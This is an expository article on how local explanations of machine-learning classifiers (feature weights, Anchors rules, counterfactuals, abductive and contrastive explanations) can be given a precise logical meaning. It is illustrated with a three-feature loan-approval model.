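# Can local explanations of AI models be given a logical semantics?

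## What does a local explanation say about a model?

A local explanation of a machine-learning model explains why the model gave one particular output for one particular input. For instance, when a bank's software declines a loan application, the bank might send the applicant a short list of the features that counted most in the decision. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people, have built dozens of methods for producing these explanations. Many of the methods work on any model, because they only feed it inputs and record its outputs. Each explanation takes the form of a set of numbers, a rule or an example. A semantics, in the logician's sense, assigns each explanation a statement about the model and specifies when that statement is true.

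Local explanations need a semantics because of how people use them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) names three purposes an explanation can serve for someone facing an automated decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. To contest the decision, the person needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and to plan a change, they need a claim about inputs other than the one they submitted. A list of numbers provides neither claim until someone defines what the numbers mean.

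### The model as a function

Logicians who study explanation treat a model as a function. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva 2022) gives the usual definitions. Each feature takes its value from a fixed domain, such as yes/no or a range of whole numbers, and the feature space is the set of all combinations of these values. A classifier is a function that assigns a class to every point in this space, and an instance is the input whose output someone wants explained. The feature space includes combinations that never occur in reality. For example, if the features are age and years in work, it contains a twenty-year-old who has worked for thirty years. Since only inputs and outputs count, two neural networks with different weights are the same model if they agree at every point.

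Take a bank that asks three yes/no questions about each applicant. I is 1 if the applicant's income is high, D is 1 if the applicant's debt is low, and G is 1 if a guarantor has promised to repay the loan should the applicant fail to. The bank's model approves a loan if and only if income is high and debt is low, or there is a guarantor:

f = (I and D) or G

| I (income high) | D (debt low) | G (guarantor) | Output |
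|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | declined |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | declined |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | declined |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approved |

The model approves five of the eight combinations. The instance to explain is (1,1,1), an approved applicant with a high income, low debt and a guarantor. Her income and low debt together are sufficient for approval, and so is the guarantor alone. This overlap causes difficulty for several kinds of explanation.

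The formula for f is a global explanation, because it describes the model's behaviour over the whole feature space. Few real models have a readable formula or a printable table, since a table for just thirty yes/no features has more than a billion rows. A local explanation accounts for only one output. A feature can matter to the model as a whole but not to a particular output. In the loan model, for example, debt affects some decisions but makes no difference for any applicant with a guarantor.

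Despite its name, a local explanation must carry information about other rows of the table to be worth having. The applicant already knows from the bank's letter that (1,1,1) leads to approval, so she would learn nothing from an explanation that concerned only that row. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimal requirement that an explanation reveal something about the function beyond the prediction itself. Much of the difficulty lies in finding out which other rows an explanation carries information about.

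### Weights, rules and changed cases

As Günther and colleagues describe it, an explanation method takes a function and a point and returns an explanation. The explanation usually has one of three forms.

The most common kind of local explanation is a list of weights, called a feature attribution. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it as a vector of real numbers, one per feature, where each number is the feature's estimated importance for the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) opens with the example of a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The paper introduces LIME, which gets its weights by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near the instance. *A Unified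 Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which divides among the features the difference between the model's average output and its output on the instance.

The second form of local explanation is a rule. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had earlier invented LIME, describe a method of the same name that searches for an if-then rule that fits the instance and under which the model's output is almost always the same. They tried it on a model that predicts which loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. One rule was that if the credit score is 649 or lower, the model predicts "bad loan". For a middling score between 649 and 699, a rule predicting "good loan" also had to specify a loan size between $5,400 and $10,000.

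The remaining form is the counterfactual, which describes a changed case. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Their general template consists of some variables and their values, other values for the same variables, and the score that the model would have returned for those other values with everything else held constant.

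Once the user has chosen how to average, SHAP returns exactly one list of weights for a given model and instance. The same instance can have several rules or changed cases. For the loan applicant, "guarantor" and "high income and low debt" are both rules that fit her and hold without exception, and neither is more correct than the other.

### Formulas, points and entailment

We need only a little logic to state such claims exactly. A formula joins basic statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". Here the basic statements are I, D and G, and "(I and D) or G" is a formula. A formula is either true or false at each point of the feature space, or row of the table. For example, "I and D" is true at (1,1,0) and false at (1,0,1).

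One formula entails another if the second is true at every point where the first is true. "I and D" entails f because it is true only at (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and the model approves both. G also entails f, because the model approves all four points where G is true. I alone does not entail f, since the model declines at (1,0,0), where income is high.

Entailment is thus a "for all" claim, and its negation is a "there is" claim. For example, if not all high-income points lead to approval, then there is a high-income point that leads to refusal. A single row can refute a "for all" claim or prove a "there is" claim. Proving a "for all" claim or refuting a "there is" claim means ruling out such a row among all those the claim covers. Researchers have used both kinds of claim in the logical definitions of explanation they have developed since 2018. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva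 (2024) uses "for all" to state that certain features were enough for the output, which is the basis of what he calls an abductive explanation, and "there is" to state that changing certain features could alter the output.

A conditional's truth at a single point doesn't explain a decision, because too many conditionals pass that test. "If income is high, the loan is approved" is true at (1,1,1) because both halves are true there. So is "if debt is low, the loan is approved", and the same could hold for an irrelevant feature such as the applicant's shoe size. Such a conditional is informative only if it holds at every point. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) builds this requirement into its definition of the complete reason for a decision. The instance must entail the reason, and the reason must entail the formula for the class. "I and D" meets both conditions, because the applicant satisfies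 it and the model approves everyone who satisfies it. "I" meets only the first, because the model doesn't approve everyone with high income.

### What a semantics supplies

A semantics should give each explanation a statement, the conditions under which that statement is true, and therefore the inferences a reader may draw from it. A rule already supplies most of this. Suppose the bank explains the approval by "guarantor, therefore approved". The statement is that for all points in the feature space, if G is 1 then f is 1. It is true if all four rows with a guarantor are approvals, and they are. The reader may infer that the next applicant with a guarantor will be approved, whatever that person's income and debt, but may infer nothing about applicants without one. Ribeiro and colleagues restrict their anchors in the same way, saying that when a condition of the rule is not met, the reader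 does not have enough information to know what the model will do.

A changed case is even easier to check, at least in its simplest version. "With a low income and no guarantor, the model would have declined you" concerns only row (0,1,0), which is a refusal, so the statement is true. The bank might add that no change to a single feature would have had this effect. This is also true, because the three rows that differ from (1,1,1) in one place are all approvals. Wachter and colleagues want an ideal counterfactual to alter the values as little as possible, but they do not prescribe a measure of distance. Without one, "the smallest change" has no definite truth conditions when the features are quantities such as pounds of income and years of employment.

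Weights have no such obvious translation. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that provide "qualitative understanding" of how the parts of the instance relate to the prediction. This defines an explanation by its effect on the reader, and a chart can give its reader a sense of understanding without being true. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) lists "important", "responsible" and "influential" as the words usually used to describe the features that attributions highlight, but these words express three different ideas. The 2026 definition of an attribution as a vector of estimated importances also leaves importance undefined, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* has to define it separately, in terms of interventions on the features, to have a standard for testing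 explanations.

### Three readings of "income: +0.3"

If a method returns "income: +0.3" for the approved applicant, she might take it to mean that her income was enough, that high earners do better on average, or that a lower income would have hurt her. For now, we consider only the plus sign. The table below compares her with a second approved applicant, who has the same income and debt but no guarantor.

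| Reading of the plus sign | Applicant (1,1,1) | Applicant (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: high income guarantees approval | false | false |
| Averages: approval is more frequent among high-income points than among all points | true | true |
| Sensitivity: with a low income and nothing else changed, the model would have declined | false | true |

High income is not sufficient for approval, because the model rejects (1,0,0). It does raise the approval rate, since the model approves three of the four high-income points (0.75) but only five of all eight (0.625). The decision is sensitive to income for the second applicant but not for the first, who would still be approved on a lower income because she has a guarantor. For both applicants, high income is sufficient in a weaker sense, as an indispensable part of a combination that guarantees approval, because income and debt together are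 enough and neither is enough alone.

The number doesn't determine what the explanation means either. On the averages reading, the correct figure is +0.125. If sensitivity means the drop in output when income falls, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, the figure is 0 for the first applicant and 1 for the second. A score of +0.3 would match neither reading, so it would either be wrong or measure something else.

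Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, did choose a reading. They define a feature's score through changes in the model's expected prediction as feature values become known, averaged over the orders in which one could learn them. SHAP therefore belongs among the averages, though it is more elaborate than the one in the table. An average needs a population, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much depends on such choices. One can fill in the unknown features from their overall distribution or from their distribution among cases that share the known values, and the two approaches give the same result only when the features are independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey identify five kinds of such choices across the main families of methods and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues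 of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without a semantics, we can't infer from this that most of those explanations were wrong, because two lists of weights contradict each other only if they are answers to the same question.

Readers tend to want the sensitivity reading because it bears on what they could do differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad group of methods, users cannot in general tell from the scores whether a prediction is sensitive to changes in a feature. For some tasks of this kind, they do no better than guessing at random. The methods in this group are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum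 of two models are the sums of their scores. The two loan applicants are a small example of the problem, since the simple average for income is the same for both but income makes a difference to only one of them.

Weights can still be useful without a settled meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The words with high weights included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This was only a hint, but a count in the training data confirmed it. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. A loan applicant has no training data to check in this way. Even experts can wrongly generalise from a weight. In their paper on Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues show that LIME gave the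 word "not" a positive influence in one film review, and they warn that a reader could expect the same in another review where it is not true.

Two standards for judging explanations depend on this groundwork. Fidelity is how closely an explanation agrees with the model's outputs over a stated set of inputs. Consistency means that explanations of different instances do not contradict each other. (Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for another property, which compares one feature's scores in two different models.) Marques-Silva criticizes explanations that fit a declined loan application and an approved one equally well. "Your income is high", given as the whole reason for approving (1,1,1), is one such explanation, because it is also true of (1,0,0), which the model declines.

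### Explanation as argument

The demand that an explanation rule out the opposite outcome predates machine learning. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain a fact is to give an argument that has that fact as its conclusion. The premises must be true, must logically entail the conclusion, and must include at least one general law that the argument needs. They must also be testable, which follows from the other conditions when the conclusion describes an observable event. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had the premises in time could have predicted the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at speed" fails this test because many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

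The loan model fits this scheme. The applicant has a guarantor, and the model approves every applicant with a guarantor, so it approves her. Like the burst tyre, "Income: +0.3" names a circumstance but leaves out the law.

Philosophers have found the scheme hard to defend for science in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the search for an account of what separates a law from an accidental regularity as unfinished. The distinction is easier to draw for a classifier, because a rule that holds across the whole feature space has no exceptions. Suppose all of the bank's past customers with high incomes also happened to have low debt. "The model approves everyone with a high income" would then be true of every customer so far, but the counterexample (1,0,0) would still show that the regularity was accidental. Hempel later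 added a statistical variant, in which the premises only make the outcome highly probable, and a rule from Anchors closely resembles that.

A different problem with Hempel's account does apply to explanations of models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes well-known counterexamples to the claim that meeting his conditions is enough for an explanation, and the loan example can be made into another. The applicant has a high income and a guarantor, and the model approves everyone who has both, so it approves her. The premises are true, and the conclusion follows from them but would not follow without the law about whom the model approves. Yet her income is irrelevant to the approval, because with a guarantor she would have got the loan at any income.

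## How can "these features were enough" be stated in logic?

The applicant's income appeared in that argument because the law about whom the model approves was narrower than necessary. Logicians who explain classifiers exclude such arguments by requiring that the features in an explanation guarantee the output, and that removing any one of them breaks the guarantee.

### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

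Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, gives the usual definitions. Let f be the model, v the instance and X a set of features. X is a sufficient set, which the literature calls a weak abductive explanation, if

> for every x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

In words, every input that matches the instance on the features in X gets the same output as the instance.

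With three features, there are eight sets to test for the applicant (1,1,1). {G} and {I,D} are sufficient, since G and "I and D" each entail approval. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because fewer inputs then have to receive the same decision, so {I,G}, {D,G} and {I,D,G} are also sufficient. Neither {I} nor {D} is sufficient, and the empty set would be sufficient only if the model approved everyone.

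An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. The applicant has exactly two, {I,D} and {G}. The set {I,G}, which corresponds to the argument with the irrelevant income, isn't one because {G} is enough. To test whether a sufficient set is minimal, we only need to remove one feature at a time, because if no single removal leaves a sufficient set, no larger removal can. A minimal set can still be larger than another sufficient set, as {I,D} is larger than {G}.

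This condition matters even for models that people consider readable. In a 2022 overview, Marques-Silva considers a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions and an instance whose path through the tree tests five features. An explanation read off the path would list all five, but two of them are enough to guarantee the output.

### Contrastive explanations

The applicant might also ask what could have cost her the loan. A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if

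> there is an x in the feature space such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all features i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

A set of features Y is a contrastive explanation if changing the values of only those features can change the output, and no smaller set inside Y has this property.

No single change would make the model decline the applicant, but a low income and the lack of a guarantor together would, so {I,G} is a contrastive explanation. {D,G} is another because the model declines (1,0,0). {I,D} is not, because the model approves her at any income and level of debt if she has a guarantor.

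*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) describes abductive explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?". With more than two classes, "Why not?" means "Why not some other class?", though one can also ask about a particular class.

The sets name features without their values, which come from the instance. For an applicant with (0,0,0), whom the model declines, the abductive explanations are {I,G} and {D,G}, and the contrastive ones are {I,D} and {G}. These are the same four sets as for (1,1,1), with the abductive and contrastive sets swapped. But for this applicant, {I,G} means that a low income and the lack of a guarantor were enough for refusal.

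### Why each family determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with each set in the family. It is minimal if removing any member stops it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They derived this duality from an older theorem about faulty machines, but it also follows directly from the definitions.

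Every sufficient set X hits every contrastive explanation Y, meaning that they share at least one feature. Suppose they shared none. Because Y is contrastive, some input x matches the instance on every feature outside Y but has a different output. All of X lies outside Y, so x matches the instance on X. Because X is sufficient, x must then have the same output as the instance, which is a contradiction.

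Now suppose X is not sufficient. Then some input matches the instance on X but has a different output. This input differs from the instance only outside X, so changing the features outside X can change the output. If we remove superfluous features from that group one by one, we get a contrastive explanation that shares no features with X, so X is not a hitting set. Together, the two steps show that the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

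Changing the features in a set Y can change the output if and only if the features outside Y are not sufficient for it. This happens exactly when every abductive explanation includes at least one feature from Y.

We can check this on the applicant (1,1,1). Her contrastive explanations are {I,G} and {D,G}. {G} and {I,D} each hit both, while {I} misses the second and {D} misses the first. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {G} and {I,D}, which are her abductive explanations. In the other direction, a set that hits both {I,D} and {G} must contain G and at least one of I and D, so the minimal ones are {I,G} and {D,G}. Anyone with one complete list can work out the other without querying the model again. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends the duality to instances with some feature values unspecified.

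### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant to an output if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the instance. It then also occurs in at least one contrastive explanation, because, by duality, explanations of each kind are minimal hitting sets of the other kind. Removing a feature from a minimal hitting set leaves some explanation of the other kind without a hit, and that explanation must contain the feature. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that either kind of explanation can therefore define relevance.

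A feature is necessary in one sense if it occurs in every abductive explanation, and in another if it occurs in every contrastive explanation. The table compares three applicants.

| | (1,1,1), approved | (1,1,0), approved | (0,0,0), declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {I,D}, {G} | {I,D} | {I,G}, {D,G} |
| Contrastive explanations | {I,G}, {D,G} | {I}, {D} | {I,D}, {G} |
| Relevant features | I, D, G | I, D | I, D, G |
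| In every abductive explanation | none | I, D | G |
| In every contrastive explanation | G | none | none |

Duality gives both versions of necessity a plain meaning. A feature occurs in every abductive explanation exactly when changing it alone could change the output, which is the sensitivity reading of "income: +0.3". A feature occurs in every contrastive explanation exactly when it is sufficient by itself, which is the sufficiency reading. For the applicant (1,1,1), income is relevant but not necessary in either sense. A bank could correctly tell her "your income mattered" if it meant that income was relevant, but not if it meant that a lower income alone would have led to a refusal.

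### Three names and an older theory

Researchers arrived at the idea of a minimal sufficient set more than once. Marques-Silva reports that Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed it in mid-2018 for two-class classifiers, which they wanted to compile into a standard logical form. They called the sets PI-explanations, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic. A prime implicant is a conjunction that entails a formula but would not if any part were removed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva independently introduced abductive explanations in early 2019, which applied to any classifier and which they found using automated reasoning programs. Darwiche and Hirth wrote of "sufficient reasons" in 2020. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, treat the three terms as synonyms.

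The duality goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis. Reiter considered a machine whose behaviour contradicts its description, so at least one component must be faulty. A conflict is a set of components that can't all be working. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if faulty, would remove the contradiction, so it must include at least one component from each conflict.

Suppose a clerk finds a refusal filed under the record (1,1,1). The model never refuses such an applicant, so something in the record must be wrong. The guarantor entry can't be correct, since the model approves everyone who has one. The income and debt entries can't both be correct either. These conflicts, {G} and {I,D}, are the abductive explanations. The clerk has to blame the guarantor entry and one of the other two, and the two possible diagnoses are the contrastive explanations. Marques-Silva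 gives the general translation, though he concedes it can seem "somewhat artificial".

### One instance, but a rule for all

In the definition of a sufficient set, the instance only supplies the values. With the applicant's values, the set {I,D} gives the rule that a high income and low debt lead to approval, and this rule holds across the whole feature space. Marques-Silva calls such explanations "localized" because they are computed for a particular instance but hold globally. Researchers have also studied rules that hold only with high probability or only for a restricted set of inputs.

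The explanations for an instance are thus the model's minimal rules for approval whose conditions that instance meets. The applicant (1,1,1) meets the conditions of both rules, while (1,0,1) meets only those of the guarantor rule. We could also list the rules for a class without starting from an instance. Marques-Silva calls these rules global abductive explanations.

Contrastive explanations carry over to other instances less well than abductive ones. {I,G} is a contrastive explanation for (1,1,1), but not for the approved applicant (0,1,1), who has the same debt and a guarantor but a low income. He would lose the loan if he lost only the guarantor, so {I,G} is not minimal for him. An abductive explanation stays minimal for every instance that shares its values, because the test for minimality involves no other features.

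### Is this abduction?

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) argue that work on explaining classifiers has "misused" the term, because abductive explanations are restricted to the values of a sample, while abduction itself has no such restriction.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues from the same group, defines the broader notion. Given a background theory and an observation, the task is to find a formula that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. If the theory is x > 0 and the observation is x + y > 0, then y = 10 and y ≥ 0 are both solutions, but y ≥ 0 covers far more cases. An abductive explanation of an instance with y = 10 could contain y = 10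 but not y ≥ 0.

Marques-Silva calls this objection a "disconcerting qualm" and answers it with a short proof. He uses an established definition of abduction in propositional logic, in which each problem has a fixed list of hypotheses. A solution is a selection from the list that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. For a classifier, the theory describes the model, and the observation is that the output matches the instance's. The list has one hypothesis per feature, namely that the feature takes its value from the instance. Every selection is consistent with the theory because the instance makes all the hypotheses true. A selection entails the observation exactly when its features form a sufficient set. The minimal solutions are therefore the abductive explanations.

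The proof shows that the name "abductive explanation" is justified, since these explanations do solve a recognised kind of abduction problem. But the limitation that Labbaf and colleagues have in mind remains, because the only hypotheses available are the instance's exact values. A rule that requires exact values of numerical features can be true and still apply to almost nobody.

### From single values to ranges and regions

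*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that an explanation gives less insight if it lists a patient's height as 1.825 m than if it lists a range from 1.75 m to 1.84 m. An inflated explanation starts from an abductive explanation and replaces each single value with a set of values that includes it. Every input whose values fall within these sets must get the same output as the instance, and no set can be enlarged without losing this guarantee. The paper also proves that forms of the duality still hold for inflated explanations.

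One of their examples is a formula for student grades. The final score is the higher of two marks, one for an optional project and one for coursework. The coursework mark combines a quiz (30%), an exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student has 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project, and gets a B. One abductive explanation is "quiz 5 and project 8". The project secures at least a B, and with a 5 in the quiz, even full marks in the exam and homework would bring the coursework only to 8.5, which is too low for an A. The inflated version is "quiz between 0 and 6.6 and project between 7 and 8.8". Unlike the single values, these ranges show that the quiz mark matters only because it is too low for the coursework to earn an A.

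The result can depend on which range one widens first. Kolárik and colleagues use a tiny neural network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. It outputs class 1 if 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4·max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃). The instance (1,1,3) belongs to class 1, and the values x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 are sufficient for this. The table shows how much of the feature space different guarantees for class 1 cover.

| Explanation | Condition | Share of feature space |
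|---|---|---|
| Abductive | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% (a line) |
| Ranges, x₁ widened first | x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3 | 24% |
| Ranges, x₃ widened first | x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2 | 37.5% |
| Region | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |

Neither pair of ranges can grow any further, although one covers much more than the other. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) met the same problem in practice in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*. Fully widening the ranges of some features left little room to widen others, so they limited the early expansions, and the resulting explanations covered up to 72.6% more instances. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that one could require the largest possible volume. Izza and others did this for tree ensembles in 2025, with "most general explanations" that cover as much of the feature space as possible.

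The last row of the table is a space explanation, which Labbaf and colleagues propose. It can be any formula that entails the class, so it can express a relationship between features, which separate ranges cannot. In their model of heart attack risk, for example, the class depends on the combination of age and cholesterol. To find such a formula, they start from the proof that the instance can't belong to another class and extract a more general condition for which the proof still works.

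These formulas can be hard to read. For the heart attack model, which has 13 features, abductive explanations had about 8 conditions on average, while unsimplified space explanations typically had 51. Thorough pruning reduced one variant to about 4. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, another variant averaged more than 67,000 conditions. A space explanation can also simply restate the model. The broadest one for a class is the formula for the class itself, which for the approved applicant is "(I and D) or G". This formula is true of her and entails approval, but for a large neural network, the equivalent formula would be no easier to understand than the network.

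### Numerical outputs and confidence

The duality proof works for any yes/no condition on outputs that the instance's own output meets, so the output doesn't have to be a class. For a regression model, which predicts a number, the condition can be that the output stays within a chosen distance of the original. If a bank's model sets a credit limit of £5,000, a set of features might be enough to keep the limit within £500 of that figure. The chosen distance is part of the statement, and a smaller distance may require more features. Marques-Silva writes that the core concepts adapt easily to regression models.

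Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, apply a threshold to the model's confidence. They study boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The sign of the total determines the class, and its distance from zero determines the confidence. An abductive explanation guarantees only the class, so it may cover inputs that the model classifies with low confidence. They therefore compute the lowest confidence among all inputs that match an explanation, and look for minimal sets of features that keep it above the threshold.

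Ordinary abductive explanations gave weak guarantees. On a dataset of emails with 57 features, the model's confidence in the positive predictions being explained averaged 0.92, but the explanations guaranteed an average of only 0.52, just above the 0.5 at which the class changes. Raising the guarantee to 0.89 took about 19 features instead of 13. Sometimes choosing different features helps more than adding features. For one prediction from census data, made with a confidence of 0.98, an explanation with five features guaranteed 0.51, while one with six features, sharing only three with the first, guaranteed 0.89. All these figures refer to the model's own score, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong.

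### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Some researchers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, but the two can make different claims. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes them with an example that has the same formula as the loan model. In loan terms, the instance is (1,0,0), an applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor, whom the model declines. His contrastive explanations are {D} and {G}. {D} means only that the model approves some input that differs from his in debt alone.

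A counterfactual is a conditional such as "if your debt were low, you would get the loan". In the semantics of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, it is true if the consequence holds in all the closest possible worlds where the condition holds. Liu and Lorini applied this semantics to classifiers in 2023, with inputs as the possible worlds and the number of features on which two inputs differ as the distance between them. Three inputs differ from the applicant's in one feature, and the model approves two of them, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). The full counterfactual is therefore "if your debt were low or you had a guarantor, you would get the loan".

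Such a statement requires a list of all the closest inputs with a different output, which can be very long. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tried to compile these lists for 3,755 predictions by boosted trees. The computation reached its five-minute limit in 428 cases, and the longest completed list had 17,697 entries.

They propose a more modest alternative, the conjunctive counterfactual. It specifies which features change and to what values, and which features must keep their present values. The new output is then guaranteed whatever happens to the rest. The declined applicant has two:

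- If his debt becomes low and his income stays high, the model approves him with or without a guarantor.
- If he finds a guarantor, the model approves him at any income and any level of debt.

The contrastive explanations {D} and {G} don't show this difference. If an applicant pays off his debts but loses his well-paid job in the meantime, the first guarantee no longer applies, while the second would still have held.

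Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every contrastive explanation can be extended to a conjunctive counterfactual that changes the same features. For {D}, we start with the approved input (1,1,0) and find an abductive explanation for it that contains D, which is {I,D}. The other feature in that explanation, I, must stay fixed. For boosted trees, the median counterfactual in their experiments changed one feature and kept seven fixed. For neural networks, the median number of fixed features was 17, on datasets that had 27 features on average, so these guarantees allowed few other features to change.

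## What if a rule holds only most of the time?

A rule without exceptions often needs many conditions, and proving that it has none requires a logical description of the model. Anchors avoids both difficulties by searching for rules that hold most of the time, which only requires running the model on many inputs. Such a rule gives a weaker guarantee than a sufficient set, and whether it holds most of the time depends on the distribution those inputs are drawn from.

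### How Anchors finds a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues rate a rule by its precision and its coverage. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that get the same output as the instance being explained, and coverage is the share of all inputs that match the rule. Both depend on the choice of distribution from which inputs are sampled. An anchor is a rule that the instance matches and whose precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage.

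Suppose all eight rows of the loan model are equally likely. For an approved applicant, the numbers are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 5/8 | 1 |
| income high | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| debt low | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| guarantor | 1 | 1/2 |
| income high and debt low | 1 | 1/4 |

With τ at 0.95, the anchor for the applicant (1,1,1) is "guarantor", because it covers twice as many inputs as "income high and debt low". The applicant (1,1,0) has no guarantor, so the anchor is the longer rule.

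Nobody can list every input to a realistic model, so Anchors estimates precision from samples. For tabular data, it holds the features in the rule fixed and fills in the others from a row of real data. A sample can therefore combine a high income with the debts of someone who earns little. For text, Anchors replaces the words outside the rule with similar words.

Anchors starts its search with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To estimate the precision of a candidate rule, it draws inputs that match the rule, runs the model on them and checks whether each output is the same as the instance's. Choosing among the candidates resembles finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible, where each candidate is a machine and each sample is a play. Anchors keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision and draws more samples for the candidates that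 are hardest to tell apart. It takes the ten best into the next round and accepts a rule once the lower end of its interval exceeds τ. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so Anchors drops any candidate that already covers less than the best anchor found so far.

The search always ends, because a rule that lists all the instance's values has a precision of 1. For predictions near the boundary between two classes, the rule may need to include most of those values. Ribeiro and colleagues show a census record that the model assigned to the high-salary class with a probability of only 0.57. The record had twelve features, and its anchor had nine conditions.

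### What an anchor asserts

Suppose Anchors returns "income high, therefore approved". This means that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the model approves at least a share τ of the high-income inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. The threshold τ leaves room for high-income inputs that the model doesn't approve, and δ, usually 0.05, allows for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, keeps this definition.

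More samples reduce the risk of overestimating a rule's precision, but they cannot prove that the rule is an entailment. If someone picks a rule in advance and it passes 59 random trials without an exception, they can be 95 per cent confident that its precision is at least 0.95, because a less precise rule would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time. Showing that the rule has no exceptions would require a proof or a check of every matching input.

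Whether a rule qualifies as an anchor depends on the sampling distribution. When all rows are equally likely, "income high" has a precision of 3/4 and fails the test. Now suppose that 90 per cent of applicants have low debt, half have a guarantor, and the three features are independent. Among high earners, the model then approves the 90 per cent with low debt and half of the remaining 10 per cent, which makes 95 per cent, so "income high" just qualifies even though the model hasn't changed. "Income high and debt low" entails approval, so its precision is 1 under any distribution that contains such applicants. A precision of 1 under a single distribution is weaker than entailment, since it shows only that this distribution never produces an exception.

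A reader can infer less from an anchor than from an entailment. One declined applicant with a high income refutes "the model approves everyone with a high income", but not "the model approves 95 per cent of applicants with a high income". The bank could truthfully tell the applicant (1,0,0) the second statement even though the model declines every applicant with exactly his values.

Two anchors can also give opposite predictions for the same input. With equally likely rows and a threshold of 0.75, "income high, therefore approved" and "no guarantor, therefore declined" both qualify as anchors and match the applicant (1,0,0). Two entailments can't conflict like this, because the model gives each input only one output. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts possible but unlikely at high precision, and suggest raising the threshold if one occurs, which tends to make the rules more specific.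 *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) applied Anchors to boosted trees on six datasets and found that higher thresholds produced a larger number of distinct rules, so fewer instances shared each one.

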